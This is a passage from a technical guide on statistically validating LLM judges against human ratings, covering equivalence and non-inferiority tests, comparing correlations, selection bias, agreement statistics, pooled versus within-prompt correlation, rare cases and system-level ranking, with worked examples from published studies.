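An equivalence test also requires that the judge is not *better* than a person by more than the margin. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and McKay, 2025) uses one to test whether a language model can join a group of human raters without being distinguishable. It replaces a person's ratings with the model's and measures how much the group's agreement changes. The model passed on MovieLens 100K, a set of film ratings (p = 0.004), but not on PolitiFact, a set of fact-checked political statements (p = 0.155).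 The PolitiFact data could not rule out a difference larger than the margin, but this doesn't prove that there was one.

The second condition is usually a mistake for a developer who wants good labels, because it rejects a judge for being more consistent than people. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) simulated judges that were less noisy than the human raters. With 200 items, about 98% of these judges passed a non-inferiority test, but only 3% passed an equivalence test with the same margin. An equivalence test makes sense when the purpose is to reproduce the variety of human opinion, because an unusually consistent judge would hide that variety.

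### The alternative annotator test

The best-known non-inferiority test for judges comes from Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It needs at least three people who have rated the same items, because it uses the other raters as the standard against which to compare the judge and one person. The steps are as follows:

1. Leave out one rater. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining raters who chose the same label as the judge, and the share who chose the same label as the person left out. For numerical ratings, use the distance from the remaining ratings instead.
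2. Calculate J, the share of items on which the judge matches the others at least as well as the person does, and H, the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the judge does. Ties count towards both.
3. Test the null hypothesis that J is no higher than H − ε, where ε is a tolerance that reflects how much cheaper the judge is.
4. Repeat the first three steps for every rater, and correct the p-values for the number of tests.
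5. Calculate the winning rate, the share of raters for whom the test rejects the null hypothesis. The judge passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

Step 3 uses an ordinary paired t-test. Each item gets a value d of 1 if only the person matches the others at least as well, −1 if only the judge does, and 0 for a tie. With the average d̄ and the standard deviation s,

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s/√n)

and a sufficiently negative t favours the judge.

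Suppose that, on 100 answers, the person is closer to the other raters 25 times, the judge is closer 20 times, and they tie 55 times. Then H = 0.80, J = 0.75, d̄ = 0.05 and s = 0.67. With ε = 0.2, t is −2.2 and the one-sided p-value is 0.014. If the results were the same for all three raters, the judge would pass, even though it was closer less often than each person. With ε = 0.1, t is −0.7, the p-value is 0.23, and the judge would fail.

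Whether a model passes therefore depends heavily on the tolerance, ε. In experiments by Calderon and colleagues, almost every model passed when ε was above 0.3 and almost every model failed when it was below 0.05. They recommend 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained workers such as students and 0.1 for crowd workers, because replacing an expert saves more money and expert labels are more reliable, but they accept any value that the researcher can justify. However, these recommendations give a judge the most leeway in fields such as medicine, where mistakes may do the most harm. A developer should set ε in advance and also report the result for a stricter value.

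The t-test needs at least 30 items. Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100, which was enough in most of their cases with ε = 0.2. With ε = 0.1, judges that passed typically needed 100 to 150.

### Results, and how they relate to correlations

Calderon and colleagues tested six language models with several prompting methods on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some method. With plain instructions and no examples, no model passed on MT-Bench, where people compare two conversations, or on SummEval's ratings of news summaries.

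Their results for GPT-4o show why a correlation alone cannot answer the question of replacement:

| Task | Average r between two people | r for GPT-4o | ε | Winning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of written prompts | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.69 (pass) |
| Stars in restaurant reviews | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 (pass) |
| Features of skin lesions | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0 (fail) |
| Quality of news summaries | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0 (fail) |

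In these four tasks, GPT-4o passed when its correlation was higher than the correlation between two people. It passed with 0.47 where people agreed little, but failed with 0.67 where they agreed well. Any single minimum correlation for all four tasks would have produced at least one wrong verdict.

The summaries also show a weakness of the test. Mistral-7B, a small model, had the lowest correlation with the human ratings of the six models, 0.12, yet it was the most likely to match the other raters at least as well as the person left out. People had given 89% of the summaries a 5 for consistency with the article. Mistral gave each score about as often as people did, while the other models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time. A judge that gave every summary a 5 would probably pass on this criterion too, although it couldn't distinguish a good summary from a bad one. Calderon and colleagues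 suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels. They also found that four examples in the prompt helped other models use the scale as people did. GPT-4o-mini's average winning rate on samples of 100 summary ratings rose from 0 to 0.77, and its correlation from 0.49 to 0.60.

They also warn that a judge can pass by beating careless or unqualified raters, so they ask researchers to publish the agreement between raters along with the result.

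### Criticism and a successor

The test works poorly when many people each rate a few items. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a study of structured reasoning in language models, 288 people each judged only ten pairs of texts. With so little data for each person's test, the winning rate was uninformative, and the study reported the average of J across raters instead. That average describes the judge but does not provide a decision rule.

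Omar and colleagues, who include all three designers of the original test, built a successor to solve this problem. Their program draws items at random with replacement and picks three human labels for each. It then replaces one of the three with the judge's label and measures how much the agreement changes. The program repeats this many times, and the judge passes if agreement stays within the margin in at least 95% of the repetitions. The raters can differ from item to item because the program doesn't use information about who gave which label.

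The margin also depends on the task. By default, the judge may increase disagreement by 10%, where disagreement means 1 minus Krippendorff's α. If α is 0.6 among people, it must be at least 0.56 for the panel with the judge. If α is 0.9 among people, the panel's must be at least 0.89.

In simulations, Omar and colleagues knew the correct labels, so they could check which judges should pass. When the human raters tended to make the same mistake and the judge did not, 18% of the judges that were noisier than people passed the original test with ε = 0.1, and 2% passed the new one. On real data, the two tests agreed in 68 of 94 cases. The new test passed 44 judges overall and the original passed 42, but the tests differed sharply on some tasks. On a set of texts rated for irony, the new test passed nine judges and the original passed none. Without correct labels, nobody can tell which results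 were right, so passing only one test is weak support for a judge.

One image dataset did have correct labels. On that dataset, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the new test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

The new test needs about 100 items, and when people barely agree, its margin is so wide that a judge labelling at random can pass. In simulations with an α below 0.05, such a judge passed in 62% to 92% of runs. Omar and colleagues therefore advise using the test only if people reach an α of at least 0.2. Neither test can detect a mistake that the judge and the people share.

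### Comparing two judges on the same answers

A developer may also want to know which of two judges is better. Suppose a second judge reaches a ρ of 0.60 on the 100 answers in the running example. Its interval is 0.44 to 0.72, which overlaps with the first judge's 0.27 to 0.60. This overlap does not justify concluding that the difference could easily be chance.

Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap amounts to comparing the difference between the estimates with the sum of their margins of error. On Fisher's transformed scale the margins are 0.21 and 0.22, which add up to 0.43. Two independent estimates will rarely both miss by their full margins in opposite directions, so the correct margin for their difference is √(0.21² + 0.22²), or 0.30. The margin is smaller still when both judges score the same answers, because a mistaken human label, for example, lowers both correlations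 together and has little effect on the difference. If the two judges' scores correlate at 0.8, the margin is about 0.15, and the observed difference of 0.21 is significant even though the intervals overlap.

Williams' test, published in 1959, takes the shared answers into account. If a and b are the two judges' correlations with the human labels and c is the correlation between the judges,

t = (a − b) × √[(n − 1)(1 + c) / (2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + (1 − c)³(a + b)²/4)]

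where K = 1 − a² − b² − c² + 2abc. The result follows a t-distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom. For correlations of 0.60 and 0.45, it gives a p-value of 0.004 if c is 0.8 but 0.11 if c is 0.3. A reader who has only the two published correlations cannot carry out the test, so a developer should publish c or, better, all the scores. Steiger's test, from 1980, compares the Fisher-transformed correlations instead and usually gives a similar answer.

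Both tests assume normally distributed scores, so they are only approximate for ranks and coarse labels. Deutsch and colleagues also found that Williams' test often misses real differences. They compared ROUGE-1, the single-word version of ROUGE-2, with a damaged version that looked at only a random part of each summary. Williams' test almost never found ROUGE-1 to be better. They attribute this to ROUGE-1's modest correlations with human ratings, about 0.6 for whole systems and 0.3 for single summaries. In a translation competition where correlations averaged 0.9, the test found 81 significant differences among 231 pairs of metrics. When they lowered all the correlations so that the average was 0.6, only three remained. Any test would lose some of those differences, because a gap of a given size is harder to detect between weak correlations than between strong ones.

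A paired bootstrap compares two judges' correlations without assuming normality. It works like the bootstrap for one correlation, except that each answer keeps both judges' scores along with its human label, and the program records the difference between the two correlations in each resample. If the middle 95% of these differences excludes 0, the two correlations differ significantly.

A permutation test assumes that the two judges are interchangeable. The program puts their scores on the same scale, swaps the two scores for each answer with probability one half, and recalculates the difference between the judges' correlations. It repeats the swapping many times, and the p-value is the share of repetitions that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

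Deutsch and colleagues recommend the permutation test because it detected the damaged metric most often, but their simulation did not measure how often each test reports a difference that doesn't exist. The permutation test also assumes, as its null hypothesis, that the two judges are interchangeable, which is a stronger assumption than that they correlate equally well with human labels. When answers share prompts or models, the bootstrap has to resample whole groups of answers, and the permutation test has to swap whole groups.

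### Picking the best of several judges

Developers usually test several models and many versions of the instructions, then report the judge with the highest correlation. That correlation is too high on average, because the selected judge is likely to have matched the human labels better on these answers than it would on others.

The table shows the size of the effect for judges that all have a true ρ of 0.45, with 100 answers:

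| Judges tried | Expected best ρ if errors are independent | Expected best ρ if judges' scores correlate at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

The last column is more realistic for versions of the same instructions, because they tend to succeed and fail on the same answers.

When a study tries many combinations of model and prompt, at least one is also more likely to pass a test with a pass mark by luck. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automatic grading, applied the alternative annotator test to 103 grading criteria in economics and medicine. It tried about 56 combinations per criterion. At least one combination passed for 87.4% of the criteria, but only 41.87% of the 5,787 individual tests were passed. If 56 independent combinations each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass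 94% of the time. The overall pass rate is far above 5%, so luck cannot explain most of the passes, but it could explain those on a criterion where only one or two combinations passed. Omar and colleagues report a milder case, in which judges passed in 71 of 201 cases with one standard prompting method and in 95 when each judge was credited with its best result from up to five methods.

The alternative annotator test corrects for the number of raters but not for the number of judges tried. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, is simple, but it is strict when the judges are similar. A better solution is to choose the judge on one set of labels and measure its correlation on another. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) likewise recommends tuning a judge on answers separate from the human-labelled ones used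 for the final statistics.

### Anthropic's validation of Bloom

Most of these issues occur together in a check that the AI company Anthropic published in December 2025. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that tests how often a language model shows a given behaviour, such as sycophancy or sabotage. One model generates scenarios and plays them out with the model under test. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears.

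To validate the judge, the team hand-labelled 40 transcripts from across the range of scores, covering 12 behaviours and several types of interaction. Eleven models (12 according to the appendix) then scored the same transcripts as judges. Claude Opus 4.1's scores correlated most strongly with the human scores (ρ = 0.86), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's (ρ = 0.75).

The p-value for 0.86 with 40 transcripts is around one in a trillion. The approximate 95% intervals, 0.72 to 0.93 for Opus and 0.54 to 0.87 for Sonnet, are much more informative. Opus's lower limit is high enough to rule out a weak judge, at least for transcripts selected the same way. A random sample with fewer extreme cases would probably have given a lower correlation. With only three or four transcripts per behaviour, the result is little evidence about how well the judge scores any one behaviour.

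The strength of the evidence that Opus is a better judge than Sonnet depends on how closely their scores correlate. Williams' test gives a p-value of 0.08 if the correlation between the two judges is 0.7, 0.04 if it is 0.8 and 0.006 if it is 0.9. Gupta and colleagues report that these two models' scores agreed more closely than those of any other pair, which favours a real difference. None of these p-values accounts for Opus being the best of eleven judges.

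That choice could have inflated its correlation noticeably. If all eleven judges had a true ρ of 0.75 and made independent errors, we would expect the best to show about 0.85, almost exactly what Opus achieved. But the judges scored the same transcripts, so their errors were not independent. If their scores correlated at 0.8, we would expect the best to show about 0.82.

The runner-up's score is also evidence against pure luck. If eleven judges all had a true ρ of 0.75 and independent errors, about half would be expected to exceed 0.75, and the second best to reach about 0.82. Only Opus exceeded 0.75. Its 0.86 is probably somewhat too high, but selection alone is unlikely to explain its lead. Scoring 40 newly labelled transcripts with Opus would give an estimate free of selection bias.

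While developing Bloom, Gupta and colleagues read transcripts and repeatedly refined the judge's instructions in response to mistakes by Opus and Sonnet. They think this partly explains why the two models came first, which is another reason for caution about the ranking. The refinement is a real advantage for someone who uses Opus with the same instructions, and the team labelled the 40 transcripts only after the instructions were final. But another model might do as well with instructions adapted to its own mistakes. GPT-5's scores for the same transcript varied much more from run to run than those of the Claude models, so averaging several runs might raise its correlation.

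Bloom's main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more, so the team cares more about the two ends of the scale than about the full ranking. Confusing a 2 with a 3 doesn't change that share, although it can lower ρ. The team therefore also sorted the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). Opus and the human labels agreed most consistently in the low and high groups. In the few cases where one score was low and the other high, the team found no systematic error. The causes included very technical transcripts and borderline behaviours that people could interpret differently.

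This check is closer than ρ to how Bloom uses its scores, but 40 transcripts from across the whole scale include few near the cut-off, where moving from 6 to 7 changes whether a transcript counts. Agreement at the extremes is enough if a model's transcripts mostly score very low or very high. If many score 6 or 7, the developer needs to know how often the judge and people put those transcripts on the same side of the cut-off.

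## What a high correlation can hide

Bloom counts the transcripts that score 7 or more. Spearman's ρ uses only the order of the scores, so it cannot test whether a judge gives a 7 where people would. A judge can also get a high ρ by recognising little more than which prompt an answer belongs to, or because the sample has unusually clear cases. A high ρ can hide a judge's failure on the few answers that matter most.

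### Shifted and stretched scores

Suppose people rate 100 answers on a scale from 0 to 10, and 20 answers get each of the scores 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Four made-up judges score the same answers:

| Judge | Its scores where people gave 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | ρ | Average error | κ | Quadratic weighted κ | ICC, consistency | ICC, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1.00 | 2.0 | −0.14 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
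| Stretched | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 1.00 | 1.2 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Confused | 4, 3, 5, 7, 6 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Constant | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | undefined | 1.2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The generous judge has a perfect ρ, but it never gives the same score as people. If the developer accepts answers that score at least 6, 40 answers pass using people's scores and 80 pass using this judge's scores. Too many answers also pass with this judge at a cut-off of 4, 5 or 7. The stretched judge happens to match people at a cut-off of 6, but at 7, 40 answers pass using its scores and only 20 pass using people's.

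Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, detects both problems. The generous judge and the people each use 5, 6 and 7 for 20% of answers, so they would agree on 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 12% by chance. They agree on none, so κ = (0 − 0.12)/(1 − 0.12) = −0.14. But κ counts every disagreement equally, so the confused judge gets 0 although it is never more than one point off. A developer also can't use κ on fine-grained scores without first sorting them into the human label categories.

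Weighted κ gives larger disagreements a higher cost. The quadratic version uses the squared difference between the two scores:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared difference) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

For the generous judge this is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures what share of the variance in scores comes from differences between the answers. For one judge and one set of human scores, two common versions are approximately:

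consistency ICC = 2 × covariance / (var(human) + var(judge))

agreement ICC = 2 × covariance / (var(human) + var(judge) + (difference between the averages)²)

The second formula is also the formula for quadratic weighted κ, so with 100 answers the two statistics are almost identical. The consistency version is unaffected by a constant shift between raters, but it still falls if one rater stretches the scale. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating the different versions together, because a consistency ICC above the agreement ICC reveals a systematic difference between raters. For the generous judge, the consistency ICC is 1.00 and the agreement ICC is 0.50.

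According to *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, researchers who pick the highest-rated faces need only consistent raters, but those who select every face above a fixed score need raters who agree in absolute terms. The same distinction applies between developers who pick the best answers and those who set a pass mark.

None of the agreement statistics shows whether a judge's errors can be fixed. The stretched and confused judges both have a weighted κ of 0.80. Halving the distance of each of the stretched judge's scores from 5 would correct all its errors, but no rescaling would put the confused judge's scores in the right order. Only ρ distinguishes the two judges, so a developer should report it alongside an agreement statistic and the average and standard deviation of both sets of scores. A constant shift can be estimated from a small sample. If the differences between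 judge and human scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 100 answers are enough to estimate the average shift to within about 0.3 points.

### Correlation and agreement in published studies

*Judge's Verdict* tested 54 judges on both correlation and agreement (κ). The judges and three people rated how well answers matched a reference, on a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1. The first test required a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human rating, and 36 judges passed. The second required a judge's κ with the people to be no more than one standard deviation below the average κ between people, which was about 0.80. Of the 36 judges that passed the first test, 27 also passed the second.

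The paper concludes that correlation alone is insufficient and illustrates this with a hypothetical judge that has a correlation of 0.95 but a κ of 0.45. Among the real judges, the highest correlation was 0.880. The 27 that passed all had correlations of at least 0.826, and the nine that failed the second test had at most 0.823, so raising the first threshold to 0.825 would have selected the same judges. This may be because a three-level scale with shared instructions leaves little room for a judge to be consistently generous. The number that passed also depends on the limit chosen. A limit of half a standard deviation would have left 18 judges, and one and a half would have left 29.

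*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) shows a clearer difference between correlation and agreement. Three models marked 1,400 scientific plots from 0 to 5. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest ρ with human marks, 0.909 against 0.881 for Gemini 3 Pro, but its quadratic weighted κ, which measures agreement, was lower, at 0.802 against 0.926. When the marks for 14 plots were added to give a total out of 70, Claude's total was off by 6.6 marks on average and Gemini's by 4.2. Pairs of human markers differed by between 2.4 and 5.2. Claude might therefore suit a developer who needs only a ranking, but Gemini is the better choice when the marks themselves matter.

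The same study shows that a judge can get much worse while its correlation stays high. Five models marked 1,151 answers to school and textbook questions, first without a solution and then with a deliberately wrong one that had, for example, a flipped sign or a result ten times too large. The average error of the models' combined mark rose from 13% to 32% of the available marks, but the combined mark's ρ fell only from 0.85 to 0.77. GPT-3.5 had written the answers, so the figures may differ for students' work.

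On essays, by contrast, the models had a low average error but almost no rank correlation with the human marks. When Yeadon and colleagues showed them example essays with their marks, the average error of the combined mark fell from 13.4 to 3.2 out of 100, but ρ across the 55 scripts was 0.03. Two human markers differed by 6.8 on average, so the models seemed better than people, but they had mostly learned what a typical mark looks like. Similarly, the constant judge above has a smaller average error than the generous one, even though it doesn't distinguish between any answers.

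That ρ is weak evidence against the models, though, because the human markers barely agreed on the order either. Their single-rater ICC was 0.035. By the ceiling formulas, the average of five such markers has a reliability of about 0.15, so a perfect judge would correlate with it at only about 0.39. Given the uncertainty in the ICC, that ceiling could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.62.

Agreement between a judge's own repeated scores cannot replace either statistic. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small, locally run models each scored 300 answers three times, from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%. Their Pearson correlations with the average of nine human raters were only 0.275 and 0.340. On average, LLaMA scored answers 23.0 points too high and Qwen 9.5 points too high.

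Noisy human labels cannot explain these results, since the average of the nine people's labels had a reliability of 0.996. The two models correlated with each other at 0.531, higher than either did with people, so agreement between the models would also have been misleading. LLaMA was more repeatable than the other model, but it had a lower correlation with people and a larger error.

The overall figures also combine very different results. LLaMA's correlation was 0.59 on factual questions and 0.03 on mathematics, while Qwen's was 0.68 and 0.51. Each category has only 60 answers to 20 questions, so these values are uncertain. Still, a developer who wanted a judge for mathematics would learn little from LLaMA's overall correlation of 0.275.

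### Pooled and within-prompt correlations

Pooling can also produce a high correlation that exists in none of the groups. In this made-up dataset, three prompts have four answers each:

| Prompt | Human scores | Judge's scores | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 4, 1, 3 | 0 |
| Medium | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 5, 7 | 0 |
| Easy | 9, 10, 11, 12 | 10, 12, 9, 11 | 0 |
| All 12 answers | | | 0.90 |

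The judge knows which prompts tend to get good answers, but it can't tell a good answer from a bad one to the same prompt. The pooled correlation is high because most of the variation lies between prompts. The overall average is 6.5 and the prompt averages are 2.5, 6.5 and 10.5, for the people and the judge alike. Multiplying the judge's and the people's distances from the overall average and adding up the products gives a total that splits into two parts:

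- Between prompts: 4 × (4² + 0² + 4²) = 128
- Within prompts: 0

The squared distances add up to 143 for each set of scores, so the pooled correlation is 128/143 = 0.90. To get the within-prompt correlation, the developer subtracts each prompt's average from its scores, separately for the judge and the people, and correlates what is left, which gives 0/15 = 0.

In general, if B is the share of variance that lies between prompts,

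pooled r = r(between) × √(B(human) × B(judge)) + r(within) × √((1 − B(human)) × (1 − B(judge)))

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) measured both correlations. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. Its scores had a pooled correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores but a within-prompt correlation of 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Putting these figures into the formula gives a between-prompt correlation of about 0.53. Differences between prompts therefore contribute 0.41 of the pooled 0.47, and differences between answers to the same prompt contribute the other 0.06.

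*Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) exposes this problem with "sentinel" metrics, which are trained on human ratings but without some of the information needed to judge a translation. One was given only the source sentence, from which it could still learn, for example, that sentences with many names tend to be translated badly. On Chinese–English data it ranked fourth by pooled correlation, ahead of a judge based on GPT-4. When the researchers computed correlations only among translations of the same source sentence, the sentinel fell to last place and the GPT-4 judge rose from seventh to joint first.

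Dilanni and Deutsch examined two dummy metrics, one of which was a source-only sentinel of this kind. Its pooled correlation was 0.262, higher than BERTScore's 0.201 and BLEU's 0.149, even though those two standard metrics compare the translation with a reference text.

How the developer groups the scores matters. Deutsch and colleagues distinguish pooled correlations from those computed within each source sentence or within each system and then averaged. Grouping by system doesn't solve the problem, because each system translates both easy and hard sentences. In the study by Perrella and colleagues, the source-only sentinel ranked third with this grouping.

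Pooling by model can mislead in a similar way. A judge that recognises a strong model's style and scores all its answers highly may have a good pooled correlation but miss that model's bad answers. Pooling can also make a judge look worse than it is. When Dilanni and Deutsch added a random amount to all the scores for each source sentence, the pooled correlation fell, even though the order within each sentence stayed the same. These shifts don't matter to a developer who only compares answers to the same prompt.

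The developer needs at least two answers per prompt to compute a within-prompt correlation, and the estimate is less precise because subtracting each prompt's average leaves fewer degrees of freedom. With five answers to each of 20 prompts, a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 has a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 0.46. If each prompt has only one answer, the developer can still ask the judge to predict scores from the prompts alone. If those predictions correlate with the human labels almost as well as the real scores do, the judge may be using little information from the answers.

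### The spread of the sampled answers

A correlation depends on how much the answers differ in quality. Suppose people give eight answers the scores 1 to 8, and a judge swaps each neighbouring pair, giving 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 8, 7. The judge's scores correlate with the human scores at ρ = 0.90. On the middle four answers alone, ρ is 0.60. Every score is still off by one point, but that error is larger relative to the range of scores.

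A standard formula predicts the change. If a new sample's human scores have u times the standard deviation of the old ones,

new r = u × r / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

If the running example's 0.45 came from a sample with the natural spread of quality, a sample with 1.5 times that spread would give about 0.60, and one with half that spread would give about 0.24. The formula assumes that the judge's average score rises in a straight line with quality and that its errors are equally large everywhere. It applies to Pearson's r, so it is only a guide for ρ.

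Correlations are harder to compare between studies when the answers they rated vary by different amounts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found correlations between LLM judges and experts from 0.40 to 0.94 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.69. Some of that range could come from differences in how varied the answers were.

System-level correlations have the same weakness. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026), which uses questions from Japan's national school assessment, compared models' accuracy under human grading with their accuracy under GPT-4o grading. The correlation across models was 0.90 for science but about 0 for Japanese. The paper attributes the low correlation for Japanese partly to a narrow range of scores, since every model's accuracy was close to 25% under human grading, and partly to having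 only four open-ended questions.

*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* shows how much a correlation can depend on which items are included. The task is to decide whether entries in two databases describe the same thing. Two people scored 102 pairs of entries from 0 to 10, with 50 pairs labelled as matches and 52 as non-matches. Three LLM judges' scores correlated with the human consensus at 0.86 to 0.92 across all pairs. The correlations were 0.78 to 0.87 among the non-matches, but only 0.23 to 0.41 among the matches.

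The study advises caution in concluding from the low figures that the judges cannot assess matches. People scored all the matches high, which lowers a rank correlation even for a good judge, and the groups are small. With 50 pairs, the interval for the lowest correlation runs from about −0.06 to 0.48. The high overall figure needs as much caution, because a judge that put every match above every non-match but ordered the pairs within each group at random would reach a ρ of about 0.75 if there were no ties.

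Half of those pairs were matches because the researchers chose them that way. Balanced sampling helps in studying rare labels. If 10% of answers are good, a random sample of 100 contains about ten good answers, and a balanced sample contains 50. But balancing also changes the correlation. A fine-grained judge with a ρ of 0.45 on a 90/10 split would have a ρ of 0.75 on a 50/50 split, although it would be no better at telling good answers from the others.

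The developer can undo the change by weighting each answer by its label's natural share divided by its share in the sample. Here the good answers would get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and the others 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The weighted ρ estimates the natural one, but with roughly the precision of 61 unweighted answers. Developers don't know the labels until people rate the answers, so they often balance the sample by the judge's scores instead. The weights then come from the distribution of those scores in the whole pool, which is easy to compute.

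### Rare cases

Suppose a judge puts 97 of 100 answers in exactly the human order but ranks the three worst, which contain dangerous medical advice, above all the others. Its ρ is still 0.83. With only one such answer, ρ would be 0.94. A developer who uses the judge to find dangerous answers also needs to know its sensitivity (the share of dangerous answers it flags) and its specificity (the share of harmless answers it does not flag).

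Small validation sets contain too few rare cases to measure sensitivity. If 1% of answers are dangerous, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. If the developer finds five and the judge flags them all, the exact 95% interval for sensitivity still runs from 48% to 100%, because a judge with 48% sensitivity would flag all five about 2.5% of the time (0.48⁵). The lower limit rises to 69% with ten out of ten and to 83% with 20 out of 20. To reach a lower limit of 90%, the developer would need about 35 dangerous answers, all flagged, which at a 1% rate means labelling about 3,500 answers.

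Even a judge with known and apparently good accuracy can raise mostly false alarms. Take a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and 10,000 answers of which 100 are dangerous. The judge flags 90 of the dangerous answers and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only 90 of its 585 alarms (15%) are right. The same judge looks very different on a balanced validation set:

| Statistic | Half the answers dangerous | 1% dangerous |
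|---|---|---|
| ρ between flags and labels | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Cohen's κ | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Agreement with people | 92.5% | 95% |
| Share of alarms that are right | 95% | 15% |

Raw agreement is higher in the last column only because nearly all the answers are harmless. A judge that never flagged anything would agree with people 99% of the time. Perfect sensitivity, which means catching all 100 dangerous answers, would raise the share of correct alarms to only 17%, while raising specificity to 99.5% would bring it to about 65%. The judge's alarm rate would also overestimate how common dangerous answers are, giving 5.9% instead of 1%. A bias-corrected estimate is designed to remove this error.

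A developer can find more rare cases by choosing which answers people check. Yeadon and colleagues considered having a person check the questions on which their five models disagreed most. On the school and textbook questions, the 20% with the most disagreement contained 59% of the total marking error. On the plots, this method did no better than choosing at random.

A high correlation can also hide mistakes that all the models share. On 13 of the 1,151 questions, all five models gave full marks to an answer that the human reference scored as zero. These answers had plausible numbers and units but the wrong value. Giving the models the correct solution reduced such cases to two, but the number of fully correct answers that all five scored as zero rose from 9 to 12.

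To find shared mistakes, people also have to check a random sample of the answers that no judge flagged. This takes many labels. In the example with 10,000 answers, the judge leaves 9,415 unflagged. If people check 300 of these and find no dangerous ones, the upper 95% limit on the dangerous share is still 1.2%, or about 115 missed answers. The judge flagged 90 dangerous answers, so its sensitivity could be as low as 44%.

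## What correlation is enough to rank and choose models

A developer choosing among models only needs the judge's average scores to rank them correctly. Averaging cancels random errors but not bias towards particular models, so a judge with a weak item-level correlation may rank models well or badly, depending on which kind of error is larger.

### Errors that cancel and errors that remain

Suppose a developer compares many models. A model's true quality is the average rating people would give its answers, and this varies across models with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The ratings of each model's individual answers vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The judge's score for an answer is the human rating plus a random error with a standard deviation of 2.

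The variances of independent parts add up. Human ratings therefore have a variance of 0.3² + 1² = 1.09, and the judge's scores have a variance of 1.09 + 2² = 5.09. The two share only the human rating, so their covariance is 1.09 and

item-level correlation = 1.09 / √(1.09 × 5.09) = 0.46

Averaging 1,000 answers per model divides the variance from items and judge noise by 1,000, from 5 to 0.005. The variance in true quality stays at 0.09, so the correlation between the judge's averages and true quality is

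system-level correlation = √(0.09 / (0.09 + 0.005)) = 0.97

Now suppose the judge also has favourites. It adds a fixed amount to every answer from a given model, and these amounts have a standard deviation of 0.3 across models. This adds 0.09 to the variance of the judge's scores, and averaging does not reduce it:

item-level correlation = √(1.09 / 5.18) = 0.46

system-level correlation = √(0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09 + 0.005)) = 0.70

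The first judge orders 93% of randomly chosen pairs of models correctly, and the second orders 75%. More answers help only the first:

| Answers per model | System-level correlation, no favouritism | System-level correlation, favouritism |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Favouritism accounts for less than 2% of the variance in the judge's single scores but almost half of the variance in its averages over 1,000 answers. The two item-level correlations are 0.463 and 0.459 before rounding. With 100 labelled answers, the 95% interval around either is about 0.3 wide. Even a developer who knew every other quantity in the example exactly would need roughly 300,000 labelled answers to tell the two judges apart by these correlations. In practice, that many would not be enough, because a judge with no favourites and slightly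 larger random errors (2.02 instead of 2) would have the same correlation as the second judge.

Favouritism also causes false positives in significance tests of the difference between two models' averages. If two models are equally good, such a test should find a significant difference 5% of the time. With the second judge, it finds one 24% of the time with 100 answers per model, 65% with 1,000 and 88% with 10,000. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, describe rankings that become "more confidently wrong" with more data. In their simulations, judges varied in how sharply they responded to differences in quality. A standard ranking method that ignored this gave 95% intervals whose coverage got worse as the number of comparisons grew. Their own method restored the coverage by estimating each judge's sensitivity,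 without human labels. But it has no term for favouritism, so it would count a preference that most judges share as quality.

### How far a weak correlation can go

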